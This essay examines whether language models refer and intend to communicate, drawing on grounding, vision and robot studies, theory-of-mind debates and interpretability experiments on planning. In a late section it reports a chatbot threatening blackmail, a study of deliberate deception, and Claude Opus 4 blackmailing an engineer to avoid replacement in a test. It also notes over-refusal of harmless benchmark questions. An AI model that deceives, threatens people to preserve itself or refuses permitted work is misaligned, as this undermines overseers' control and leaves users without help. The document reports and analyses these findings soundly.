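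Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these similarities partway through training:

| | "a zebra" | "a horse" | "a bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a zebra | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a horse | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Photo of a bus | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With τ = 0.5, the zebra photo's similarities become 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2, and their exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22. The right caption's share of the total is 4.95/9.49, or 0.52, which gives a loss of −log 0.52 ≈ 0.65. The average of all six losses, one for each row and each column, is 0.56. An encoder that couldn't tell the pairs apart would have an average loss of log 3, about 1.10.

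Most of the remaining loss comes from confusing the zebra with the horse. If training lowered the similarity of the zebra photo to "a horse" from 0.6 to 0.2, and of the horse photo to "a zebra" from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss would fall to 0.42. Representing stripes is a good way to do this. In a batch of zebras and buses, the encoders could do well without representing stripes, so what they learn depends on which images and captions they have to distinguish.

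Pictures also rule out some interpretations that text alone allows. A text-only model couldn't distinguish Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary English* from English. But if English* speakers called buses "zebras", their captions would accompany different photographs, and training would produce different weights. This works only where a difference in meaning is visible, and it still relies on people to write captions that match the pictures.

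In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed how little material such learning can need. They used a contrastive loss to train a network on video frames paired with what adults were saying at the time. The video, about 61 hours of it, came from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. Given one of 22 words and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It received still frames and transcripts, and unlike the child it couldn't reach for anything or see how an adult reacted.

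### How an instruction becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model can also output movements. According to *Habilis-β* (2026), RT-2 showed that developers could adapt large vision-language models to output robot actions. The company Physical Intelligence released one of RT-2's successors, π0.5, in 2025. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that π0.5's predecessor, π0, introduced a separate component, the action expert, to generate smooth movements, and that π0.5 works better in unfamiliar surroundings because it was trained on more varied data.

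Suppose someone tells a robot to put the red cup on the shelf. In the process *AdaVLA* (2026) describes, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The vision-language part processes these, and the action expert uses the results to produce a chunk of future actions. In a simpler robot policy tested in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a chunk has 16 actions with seven numbers each. Six of the numbers specify how the robot's hand should shift and turn, and the seventh controls the gripper.

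The action expert uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a usable action. In training, developers take a recorded movement A, random noise ε and a point on the straight line between them, (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ now runs from 0 to 1. They train the network to output the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε, and penalise the square of its error. If the recorded movement was 2 cm and the noise was −1, the halfway point is 0.5 and the correct output is 3. When the robot is working, it has no recorded movement to copy, so the network starts from noise and repeatedly estimates the direction. In this example, ten steps of 0.3 would take it from −1 to 2. The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

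For such a robot, confusing the red cup with a blue one has a physical result. But the training loss measures how closely the model's output matches what a human operator or another demonstrator did, not whether the cup reaches the shelf, so it penalises a different route to the same cup. This is closer to copying a text than it looks, although the demonstrated movement did depend on where the cup was. Reinforcement learning could instead reward the robot when a sensor detects the cup on the shelf. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding through selection, internal states that tracked the cup would then have survived because they tracked it, regardless of any rater's opinion. That would be a real advance over training on human approval, at least for words such as "cup" and "shelf".

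### Whether pictures change what words mean to a model

Someone who knows the word "flower" usually also knows how flowers smell and how a petal feels. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Seven of the rating scales were general, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six covered the senses, including awareness of one's own body, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions.

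GPT-4, which was trained on pictures as well as text, achieved all six successes on the senses and actions. Its ratings improved most over those of the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual a thing is had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4's. Google's Gemini showed a weaker version of the same pattern compared with the text-only PaLM.

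The pictures may not explain GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, because the two models differed in many other ways, most of them unpublished. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the pictures. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 also matched people on taste, which pictures hardly explain.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. A model can answer that from what people have written about their experience. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings, which are words paired with numbers. The match between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from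 0.19 to 0.72, without any new sensory input. Training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so at least part of the gain was probably specific to the rating task. Before this training, GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although it accepts images.

A better test is to compare a language model with a version of itself that has had visual training. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) did this with Meta's Llama models, using text-only questions. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger one 85.5%, against 78.8%. The gap was widest for questions about concrete things. But Meta said when it released the vision models that it had left the language model's parameters unchanged while adding vision. If so, the two versions should process a text-only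 question the same way, and the difference must come from something other than visual training, such as other training or the way the researchers set up the models.

Singh and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with its vision version, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. In both pairs, the visual training had changed the language model itself. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order, and asked the models how many of each shape a program would draw. The vision models did well when they were shown the finished picture, but with only the program they did about as badly as the models that had never trained on pictures. Probes also found no more visual structure in the vision models' internal activity, so these models did not form anything like a picture from a description.

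That limit comes from the training, not the design. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a vision model to produce, from the program alone, the internal vectors it would have produced from the picture. The model got better at counting the shapes, though they had not trained it to count, and the improvement extended to drawings more complex than those in its training. This is good evidence that sight can change how a model processes text, but the task was narrow. Each program corresponded exactly to a picture, and most words have no such counterpart.

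When visual training improves a model's performance on text, the improvement may have nothing to do with meaning. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), training on images raised a model's score on a text-only retrieval task from 37.2% to 69.5%. A model trained only on text had tracked which items went together mainly by their position, which became unreliable on longer lists. Training on images seems to have produced a better way to track the pairs, which would help even if the words were nonsense.

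Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, tested a method closer to teaching a child by pointing. A language model usually starts training with a random vector for each word. Bylinina gave many words a starting vector averaged from image regions labelled with that word, then trained the model on about ten million words of ordinary text. The method made no consistent difference to grammar. The model gained 1.3 points on average on a test of what objects are like, and two to three points on a test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". But the words with image-based vectors were mostly common ones, and after adjusting for word frequency, pairs without such words had gained just as much. The experiment therefore can't show that images of cucumbers taught the model about the word "cucumber".

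Visual training that is free of language is hard to find. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) finds that image encoders trained without captions had still learned relations between written words, and between words and the objects they name. The encoders may have learned these from text inside their training pictures, many of which came from Instagram. Conversely, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) argues that pretraining on text gives language models abilities that carry over to vision, which is why a fairly small number of picture-and-text examples can be enough to connect a visual encoder. If text and pictures each carry much of the other's structure, adding one to a model trained on the other may change the model less than the contrast between "blind" and "sighted" suggests.

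### How reliably current models see

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, tests how well current models perceive. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people, and 58% of them come with a picture. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a scene that have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, and wrote close variants of each. They kept a question and its variants only if at least three of four people had got the original right. After further checks, 136 families remained, each with an original question and three variants.

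Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The single-try score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score is calculated for each family of four questions by finding the probability, for each question, that four answers drawn from the six are all correct, and multiplying the four probabilities together. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try score for that question is 83%, but the probability used in the stricter score is only 33%.

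OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on the strict score, in small part because it refused some harmless questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, on one attempt each. The best models are at least as accurate as a typical person on a single try, but nobody has measured how people would do on the strict score.

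The models make different kinds of mistakes from people, however. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. Errors about position, direction or a path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed, so these figures show where models are still weak, but not how often they misperceive pictures in everyday use. In the larger pool of candidate questions, visual questions were the easiest kind for people and the hardest for the models. Longer reasoning also helped little on visual questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses with 2,876 visual questions that people find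 easy.

### Seeing something and referring to it

A person who miscounts the mugs on a table is still referring to those mugs, or her answer couldn't be wrong about them. So the errors in Humanity's First Exam are not evidence that the models' words fail to refer. A perfect score would not be evidence that they do refer, either. A barcode scanner hardly ever misreads a label, but few people would say it means anything by the price it displays.

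A speaker also doesn't have to perceive a thing to refer to it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or with little sight represented colours, and responded to colour words, much as sighted people do. A blind person who says that ripe tomatoes are red says something true about their colour. If she can refer to red because she uses the word competently, it is hard to see why a text-only model should fail to do so simply because it has never seen the colour.

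But a blind person has touch, hearing and a body, and knows tomatoes in other ways. The example shows that someone can do without the sense that a particular word seems to call for, but it doesn't show that a speaker could do without any senses, like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still argues that people's sensory and bodily capacities connect their words to things, and that ChatGPT completely lacks this connection. On his view, a camera might give a model its first connected words, and text could then teach it many of the rest. Causal theorists would reply that the tomato growers and painters who talk about red have already made the connection, and that a text-only model inherits it. Experiments on ratings or drawings can't decide between these views, because both sides can accept every result.

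Sight makes possible one kind of reference that text alone can't supply. Nobody has named the second mug from the left on somebody's kitchen table, so no chain of earlier speakers leads to it. A text-only model can refer to it only through what the user says about it. A model with a camera receives a signal that the mug itself caused, and could single it out before anyone had mentioned it. Accurate perception matters here, since a model that confuses left and right may pick out the wrong mug, and mistakes about position are the most common kind in Humanity's First Exam.

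Unlike a text-only model, a model with a live camera could also detect its own errors, as the laboratory in Reynolds's example can. For example, it could check the mug's position again after someone had moved it. The camera would help with mugs and shelves, but much less with the sentence about Madrid. Laws and institutions make a city a capital, and even a robot walking through Madrid would have to rely on what people say and write to learn that it is one.

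## Whether a text generator can intend to communicate

A robot that has picked out a mug with its camera has something to refer to, but that gives it no reason to tell anybody about the mug. On Grice's account, a speaker who means something is openly trying to change a hearer's mind. Stone and Stojnić give three reasons to doubt that chatbots have this aim, and all three start from the reward developers use in post-training.

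### What the reward leaves out

A clerk who wants a visitor to know that Madrid is the capital of Spain cares about conveying that proposition, and could use many different sentences to do it. A reward model scores particular texts. Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees it will consistently score texts that express one proposition above texts that express another. It may instead give higher scores to certain words. Suppose a user asks whether the capital is Madrid or Barcelona, and says she thinks it's Barcelona. If training rewarded agreeable wording, a chatbot might reply "Yes, it's Madrid", even though the "yes" doesn't agree with anything she said.

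So the reward may or may not produce an intention to inform. Stone and Stojnić treat the reward model as a record of the chatbot's preferences. Normally, though, the reward model runs only during training, and the trained network answers users without it. Inferring the network's aims from the reward score would be another case of the redescription fallacy. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but people have other aims too, such as telling each other the football results.

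The next doubt is about commitment, which philosophers use to distinguish an intention from a mere objective. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman started from the fact that people have too little time to keep weighing every option. Once the clerk has decided to send the visitor to the Prado, she stops considering other museums, works out how to explain the route, and rules out plans that would get in the way. She may miss a better idea as a result. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made this precise in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). On their definition, an agent has *p* as a persistent goal when

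- (a) it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- (b) it has the goal that *p* become true later; and
- (c) it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

Roughly, to intend an action is to have the persistent goal of knowingly carrying it out.

Reinforcement learning teaches a chatbot to approximate whatever choice earns the most reward, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that this involves commitment to any particular outcome. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a guessing game that supports their doubt. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally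 well. Apparently it never settled on one object at the start, as a person playing fairly would.

Newer systems add features to the bare model, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and written reasoning. Stone and Stojnić argue that these additions constrain the choice of text but don't change the preferences behind it or make the model better at recognising what the user needs to know. The guessing game suggests that they underrate written reasoning. Suppose the model first writes "kettle" in notes the user can't see, and the surrounding software keeps those notes in the model's input. The model's later answers can then depend on "kettle", and it can name the kettle every time the user regenerates the final reply.

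The argument is harder to sustain for agents that work over many steps. An agent repairing a program may write a plan, edit the code, run the tests and try something else when they fail. It stops when the tests pass or when it concludes that it can't fix the fault. This is the pattern in condition (c). Some of the training for such agents also scores the results of the text, such as whether the program ran. The doubt about commitment is therefore much weaker for agents. But the agent's goal is to make the tests pass, and it could have that goal without intending to inform the program's owner of anything. Its closing message, "All tests now pass", may be only the kind of ending that training rewarded.

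The remaining doubt is about the hearer. Stone and Stojnić object that the reward, which reflects the preferences of paid raters in general, doesn't follow the beliefs of the person now typing. Raters also reward other things besides being understood. This is less damaging than it sounds, because doctors learn from patients in general and can still treat the one in front of them, and raters may well prefer replies that suit the person asking. Whether a model has learned to take account of a particular user's beliefs depends on what it can represent about minds.

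### Whether a model can have beliefs about beliefs

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. He takes no position on whether the models have intentions at all, but argues that they can't have intentions about anybody's beliefs, because they don't understand causes.

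His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. In the month after a church there had prayed for rain, the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because a long dry spell drove people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

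P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but this does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do(prayer)" means that somebody makes the prayer happen regardless of the weather. The bare records fit the hypothesis that prayer brings rain just as well. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such statistics unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models start with none.

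Tiehen adds two premises. The first is that people understand minds through a causal theory, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", so a system with no grasp of causes has no concept of belief. The second is that asserting something requires a communicative intention, which is partly about the hearer's beliefs. It follows that a language model can't assert anything. If the church in Murcia had a chatbot that posted "Please God, make it rain" whenever a user mentioned a drought, the chatbot would not be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond.

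The argument is weakest where it applies Pearl's point to language models. Pearl's point concerns a table of observations, such as dates of prayers and dates of rain. A model's training text also contains the economists' conclusion that drought explains both, and people learn most of what they know about causes from statements like that. The text also includes reports of experiments in which somebody intervened. Reinforcement learning lets the model intervene for itself. An agent that changes a line of code and sees a test pass has the kind of evidence that the church records lack. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic about causal learning, and his main aim is to work out what follows if Pearl is right.

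Language models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one story, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look where she had left it. Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) asked about up to six layers of mental states, as in "I know that you believe that I want…", and on the six-layer questions GPT-4 got 93% right and people got 82%. Tiehen replies that the word "belief" can be observed even though beliefs themselves can't. A model can learn which words go with "believes" and "looks for" without ever inferring a hidden cause. No score on a written test could rule this out, so the tests alone can't settle the dispute.

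As he admits, his argument also doesn't apply to some theories of speech acts. If asserting something means expressing a belief, and a speaker can express one without having the concept of belief, a model might assert things without any theory of mind.

### A standard that people may fail

Three-year-olds tell their parents all sorts of things, yet they typically fail the test about Alice's photo. Either young children don't mean what they say, or it is too strict to require that speakers have intentions about other people's beliefs. Some philosophers conclude that the requirement is too strict. They also argue that research on people has refuted the Gricean picture of linguistic competence, and that without that picture we have no good reason to deny that language models have communicative intentions.

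The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two of the answers Grice's defenders have given. Grice himself held that his analysis belongs to a different level of explanation from an account of the processes in a speaker's head. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory does make a psychological claim, but a less demanding one. It holds that people recognise intentions through a fast, specialised process, so a child doesn't have to reason through Grice's clauses.

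Research on speech production also suggests that a chatbot's automatic word choice doesn't show that it lacks an intention. According to the models that Stone and Stojnić draw on, a speaker starts with a message they want to convey, and unconscious processes then select the words, their grammatical forms and finally their sounds. But lowering Grice's standard doesn't show that a chatbot's output starts with something it wants to convey.

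When a toddler says "dog", she also points, checks whether her father is looking and tries again if he isn't. That persistence is condition (c) applied to a hearer's attention, and it is a good reason to think she wants to show him something, even if she couldn't pass a false-belief test. The corresponding evidence for a chatbot would be that it keeps trying until the user has understood, not only until it has produced a good reply.

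### The invented name

One argument that language models have intentions starts from the opposite view, that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and first defend it. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They argue that new sentences can also borrow their meaning from existing text, provided the process that assembles them is sensitive to whether that text was intelligible. But bibliotechnism can't easily explain how a new name produced by a model could refer to something.

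They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts for them to guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But it is very unlikely that anyone called him that in the training text, so the name almost certainly didn't acquire its reference there.

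Perhaps "Marion Starlight" got its reference from someone else's intentions. The model's creators could be the source, just as a precise thermometer's makers can give meaning to a reading of a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But it would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre when one team built the model for conversation and not when another team built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user doesn't seem essential either, because a program that generates random prompts might produce the same request. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that raters are the source, since they expect models without training on ratings to manage the task. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but then it is hard to explain why words that the wind has carved in sand mean nothing, although readers understand them.

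Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which would also predict its answers to further questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that the theory is true. They argue that anyone who gives it some chance should become more confident that models have intentions. Suppose someone gives the theory a 30% chance, and thinks the naming game raises the probability that GPT-4 has intentions from 50% to 80% if the theory is true, but leaves it at 10% if the theory is false. Her overall confidence then rises from 22% to 31%. With these numbers, the argument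 has some force, but much less than the simplicity of the explanation suggests.

Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a confused friend who plays the same game. He means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers the facts and produces the same text about Marion Starlight. They judge that the text is still about Robespierre, so the speaker's intention can't be what fixes the reference. This is a good reply to the claim that the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. But it doesn't explain why a model would keep giving answers that fit Robespierre, which is the behaviour that matters to an interpretationist.

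The game with the hidden object suggests another objection. "Born in the 18th century" fits millions of people, and GPT-4 may have settled on Robespierre only as the facts accumulated. In that case, it didn't intend to refer to him when it first produced the name. Anyone with access to the model could check by regenerating the text many times from just after the name. The model had already settled on Robespierre if every version describes him, but not if many describe Barras or Danton.

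### Beliefs without a wish to inform

Interpretationism doesn't automatically imply that a text generator has communicative intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's version, on which we treat a system as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and circumstances. The system really has them if treating it this way predicts its behaviour better than any practical alternative. When Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding.

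Frankish finds no similar reason to credit ChatGPT with a desire to inform anyone. People have such desires because they need one another's help, and a language model needs nothing. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing only that it wants to play chess. Similarly, he argues, a chatbot wants only to play "the chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce a cooperative reply. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because that was a good move in the game, and it asserted nothing. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

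One could describe people's conversation as a game too. Frankish answers that a person's words are part of a much larger pattern of behaviour, and that we have to ascribe many more desires to predict the whole pattern. So his conclusion depends on the kind of system. Suppose an agent asks a colleague for access to a server, checks whether the access has arrived, and writes again more clearly when it hasn't. A player of the chat game would have no reason to check, so we predict the agent better by supposing that it wants the colleague to grant access. The agent still has no biological needs, but Frankish uses needs as a guide to which desires to ascribe, and an assigned task can provide similar guidance.

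The task explains the agent's messages only if the agent pursues it steadily. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, see much less room for doubt. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that these abilities come with beliefs, desires and intentions, so ChatGPT must have those too. They deny that people who say it understood a question are speaking loosely or only pretending. They also object to saying that it "just" predicts text, which they compare to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just linen and cotton. And they don't accept that its strange mistakes show it has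 no mind, since children also make things up and refuse to defend what they say.

Those are good replies to bad arguments, but they don't show that the original observation is correct. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA turned users' remarks into follow-up questions by simple pattern matching, and users felt that they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Today's chatbots can do far more than ELIZA, but people felt understood by a program that understood nothing, so that feeling isn't enough to support the argument on its own. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be.

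### Whose intention it would be

Shanahan and his co-authors interpret a chatbot's apparent aims differently, as those of a character it plays. A language model has learned from the words of many people and fictional characters, and can continue a text in the manner of any of them. Post-training and the prompt make it continue as a helpful assistant. On this view, "I'm trying to help you" is the assistant character's line, and it is no more evidence of the model's own aims than Hamlet's line about loving Ophelia is evidence of the actor's feelings.

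But an actor does have intentions of his own, such as giving a good performance. Frankish's chat game would give the model only this kind of intention. Shanahan and his co-authors don't attribute even that to the underlying network, so on their view no actor is playing the characters.

Frankish also asks which thing would have the intention. It could be GPT-4 in the abstract, a copy running on a particular server, or the short-lived process that handles one conversation. The abstract model is a poor candidate, because abstract things don't cause anything. A server copy may be telling one user that a medicine is safe while warning another off it, so if there is an intention to reassure the first user, it most naturally belongs to the process handling that user's conversation. The intention would last only minutes, but that is no objection, since the clerk's intention to direct a visitor to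 the Prado doesn't last any longer.

Someone playing a part can still have real intentions. A swindler who poses as a bank clerk intends to get your password, and that aim explains how she handles an unexpected question. Hamlet's aims, by contrast, don't explain what the actor does when a light falls on the stage. If the assistant's aims guided what the system did in unscripted situations, including how it followed up a message that a user had misunderstood, it would make little difference whether we called them the character's aims or the system's. But they would still depend on the character, and an instruction to play somebody else might replace them with opposite ones.

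### What would change each side's mind

Tiehen is the most explicit about this. He expects that models that really understood minds would constantly use that understanding to get what they want, by pleading, threatening, lying and trading information. Regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would impress him far more than test scores. He discounts Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 "I can blackmail you" but did not act on the threat. He grants that an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) may be relevant, since a model in it appeared to deceive people deliberately. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it in a fictional test scenario. This is the kind of behaviour Tiehen said was missing, although the scenario was set up to invite blackmail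 and so doesn't show that models do this regularly.

Frankish holds his view only "pending strong arguments to the contrary". His reasons imply that he should reconsider if a system's words served its own needs, or if we could predict its other actions only by supposing that it wanted to affect a hearer. Stone and Stojnić propose no decisive experiment, but their doubts imply that they would have less reason for doubt if a chatbot kept to one message through many changes of wording and adjusted its explanation to what the particular user believed, even when raters in general would have preferred something else.

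On the other side, Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at naming tasks, such as drawing a new picture out of text characters and naming its parts, but said that failure would be interesting too. Their case would also be weaker if an equally simple explanation without intentions predicted a model's answers just as well. Goldstein and Levinstein would look at whether a model keeps pursuing the same goal when the situation changes.

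Cappelen and Dever would be the hardest to persuade. They don't treat blunders as evidence against a mind, and they deny that studying a network's internal workings can reveal its mental states. That leaves little besides conversation as possible evidence against their view, and chatbots are most convincing in conversation.

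## Experiments that look for a plan behind the words

A chatbot's statements about its aims are weak evidence that it has any. Researchers can also look for evidence by changing a network's internal activity, as they did with the Othello network. If something inside a model determines what it will say, they should be able to find a state that forms before the words, and changing that state should change the words.

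Such a state could be a plan in several senses. Suppose a clerk tells a visitor that the Prado closes at eight. She may have the word "eight" ready when she starts the sentence. She has also settled on the content, which she could put in other words. She intends an effect on the hearer, since she wants the visitor to know when the museum closes. And if a colleague cut in and finished her sentence with "nine", she could correctly report that she had been going to say something else. A system could plan its words without planning any effect on a hearer, and it could plan both without being able to report either. Planned words or content alone would not satisfy Grice's analysis, which requires an intended effect on the hearer.

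### Planning a word ahead

The best-known evidence that a language model plans a word in advance comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether it had planned the rhyme or improvised it at the last word, the researchers built a more readable network that approximates the original. This network breaks the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

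The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in the original model. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words leading up to the ending, dropping the comparison with "like" that the "rabbit" features had promoted. As a control, they intervened at other tokens, which did not affect the ending. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

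This is good evidence that a state at the line break caused both the ending and some of the words before it. It is less clear how often this happens, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the features. The researchers also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

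In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that causes it to produce both the word later and a context in which the word fits. Being able to predict a later word by probing the model's current activity isn't enough, because a probe could do that even with a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which involves no planning. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably plays no part in producing "is".

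They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to produce "an" correctly. In cases the models had got wrong, making those features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, but strengthening random features did not help. In couplets, though, the same models often picked out a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it.

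In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, planned ahead when writing couplets. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that call for one rhyme, such as "sing", and subtracted it from the average for lines that call for another, such as "light". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single token at the end of the first line. This changed Gemma 2 9B's continuation of a poem about a bird from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one had without the intervention.

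They also checked the words before the rhyme. They took the second line by itself, removed its last word and had the model supply a new one. Even without a first line to rhyme with, the model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced much of the effect to two attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Changing the activity of those two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets.

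The two studies disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that stand for a particular planned word, while Maar and colleagues counted any word with the right sound. The results also depend on where researchers intervene. All 23 models responded to a change at the last word of the first line, but that change may only alter which sound the model registers as the one to match. An effect from a change at the line break is better evidence that the model has already formed a plan, and only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a pronounced one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used a stricter test, copying activity from one run of a model into another. Of the models it tested, only Gemma 3 27B had a state at the line break that influenced the rhyme.

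The experiments therefore give solid causal evidence that language models can plan a word in advance, and this planning is stronger in larger models. Maar and colleagues also found it stronger after instruction training. But it usually reaches only a few words ahead, in tasks such as rhyme and grammar where the next few words depend on a later one.

### Settling the content

Planning a word is not the same as planning a message, but the rhyme study hints that the model plans more than the word itself. After the researchers added the "rabbit" features, the model ended one of its lines with "a timid hare", so those features may represent the animal as well as the word.

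G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models open-ended prompts and measured how widely the topics of the possible replies were spread. In pretrained models, many topics were still open when the reply began. In models that had also gone through post-training, the topic was largely settled before the first token. When the researchers forced the reply to start on a different topic, the model's predictions of what should follow became less certain.

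The researchers measured a model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the next token. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, about the same as choosing among six equally likely tokens. Web text differs from chat in many ways, so the researchers also had five models process each other's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. This difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

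So post-trained models treat their own text differently from similar text by others, and the difference grows with model size. It is less certain that they are following a plan for the content, because output can be predictable without being planned, like the rolls of a loaded die. A simpler explanation for the higher entropy after a change of topic is that surprising input makes a model less certain about whatever comes next. G. and Lindsey found signs of this mechanism even in a pretrained model.

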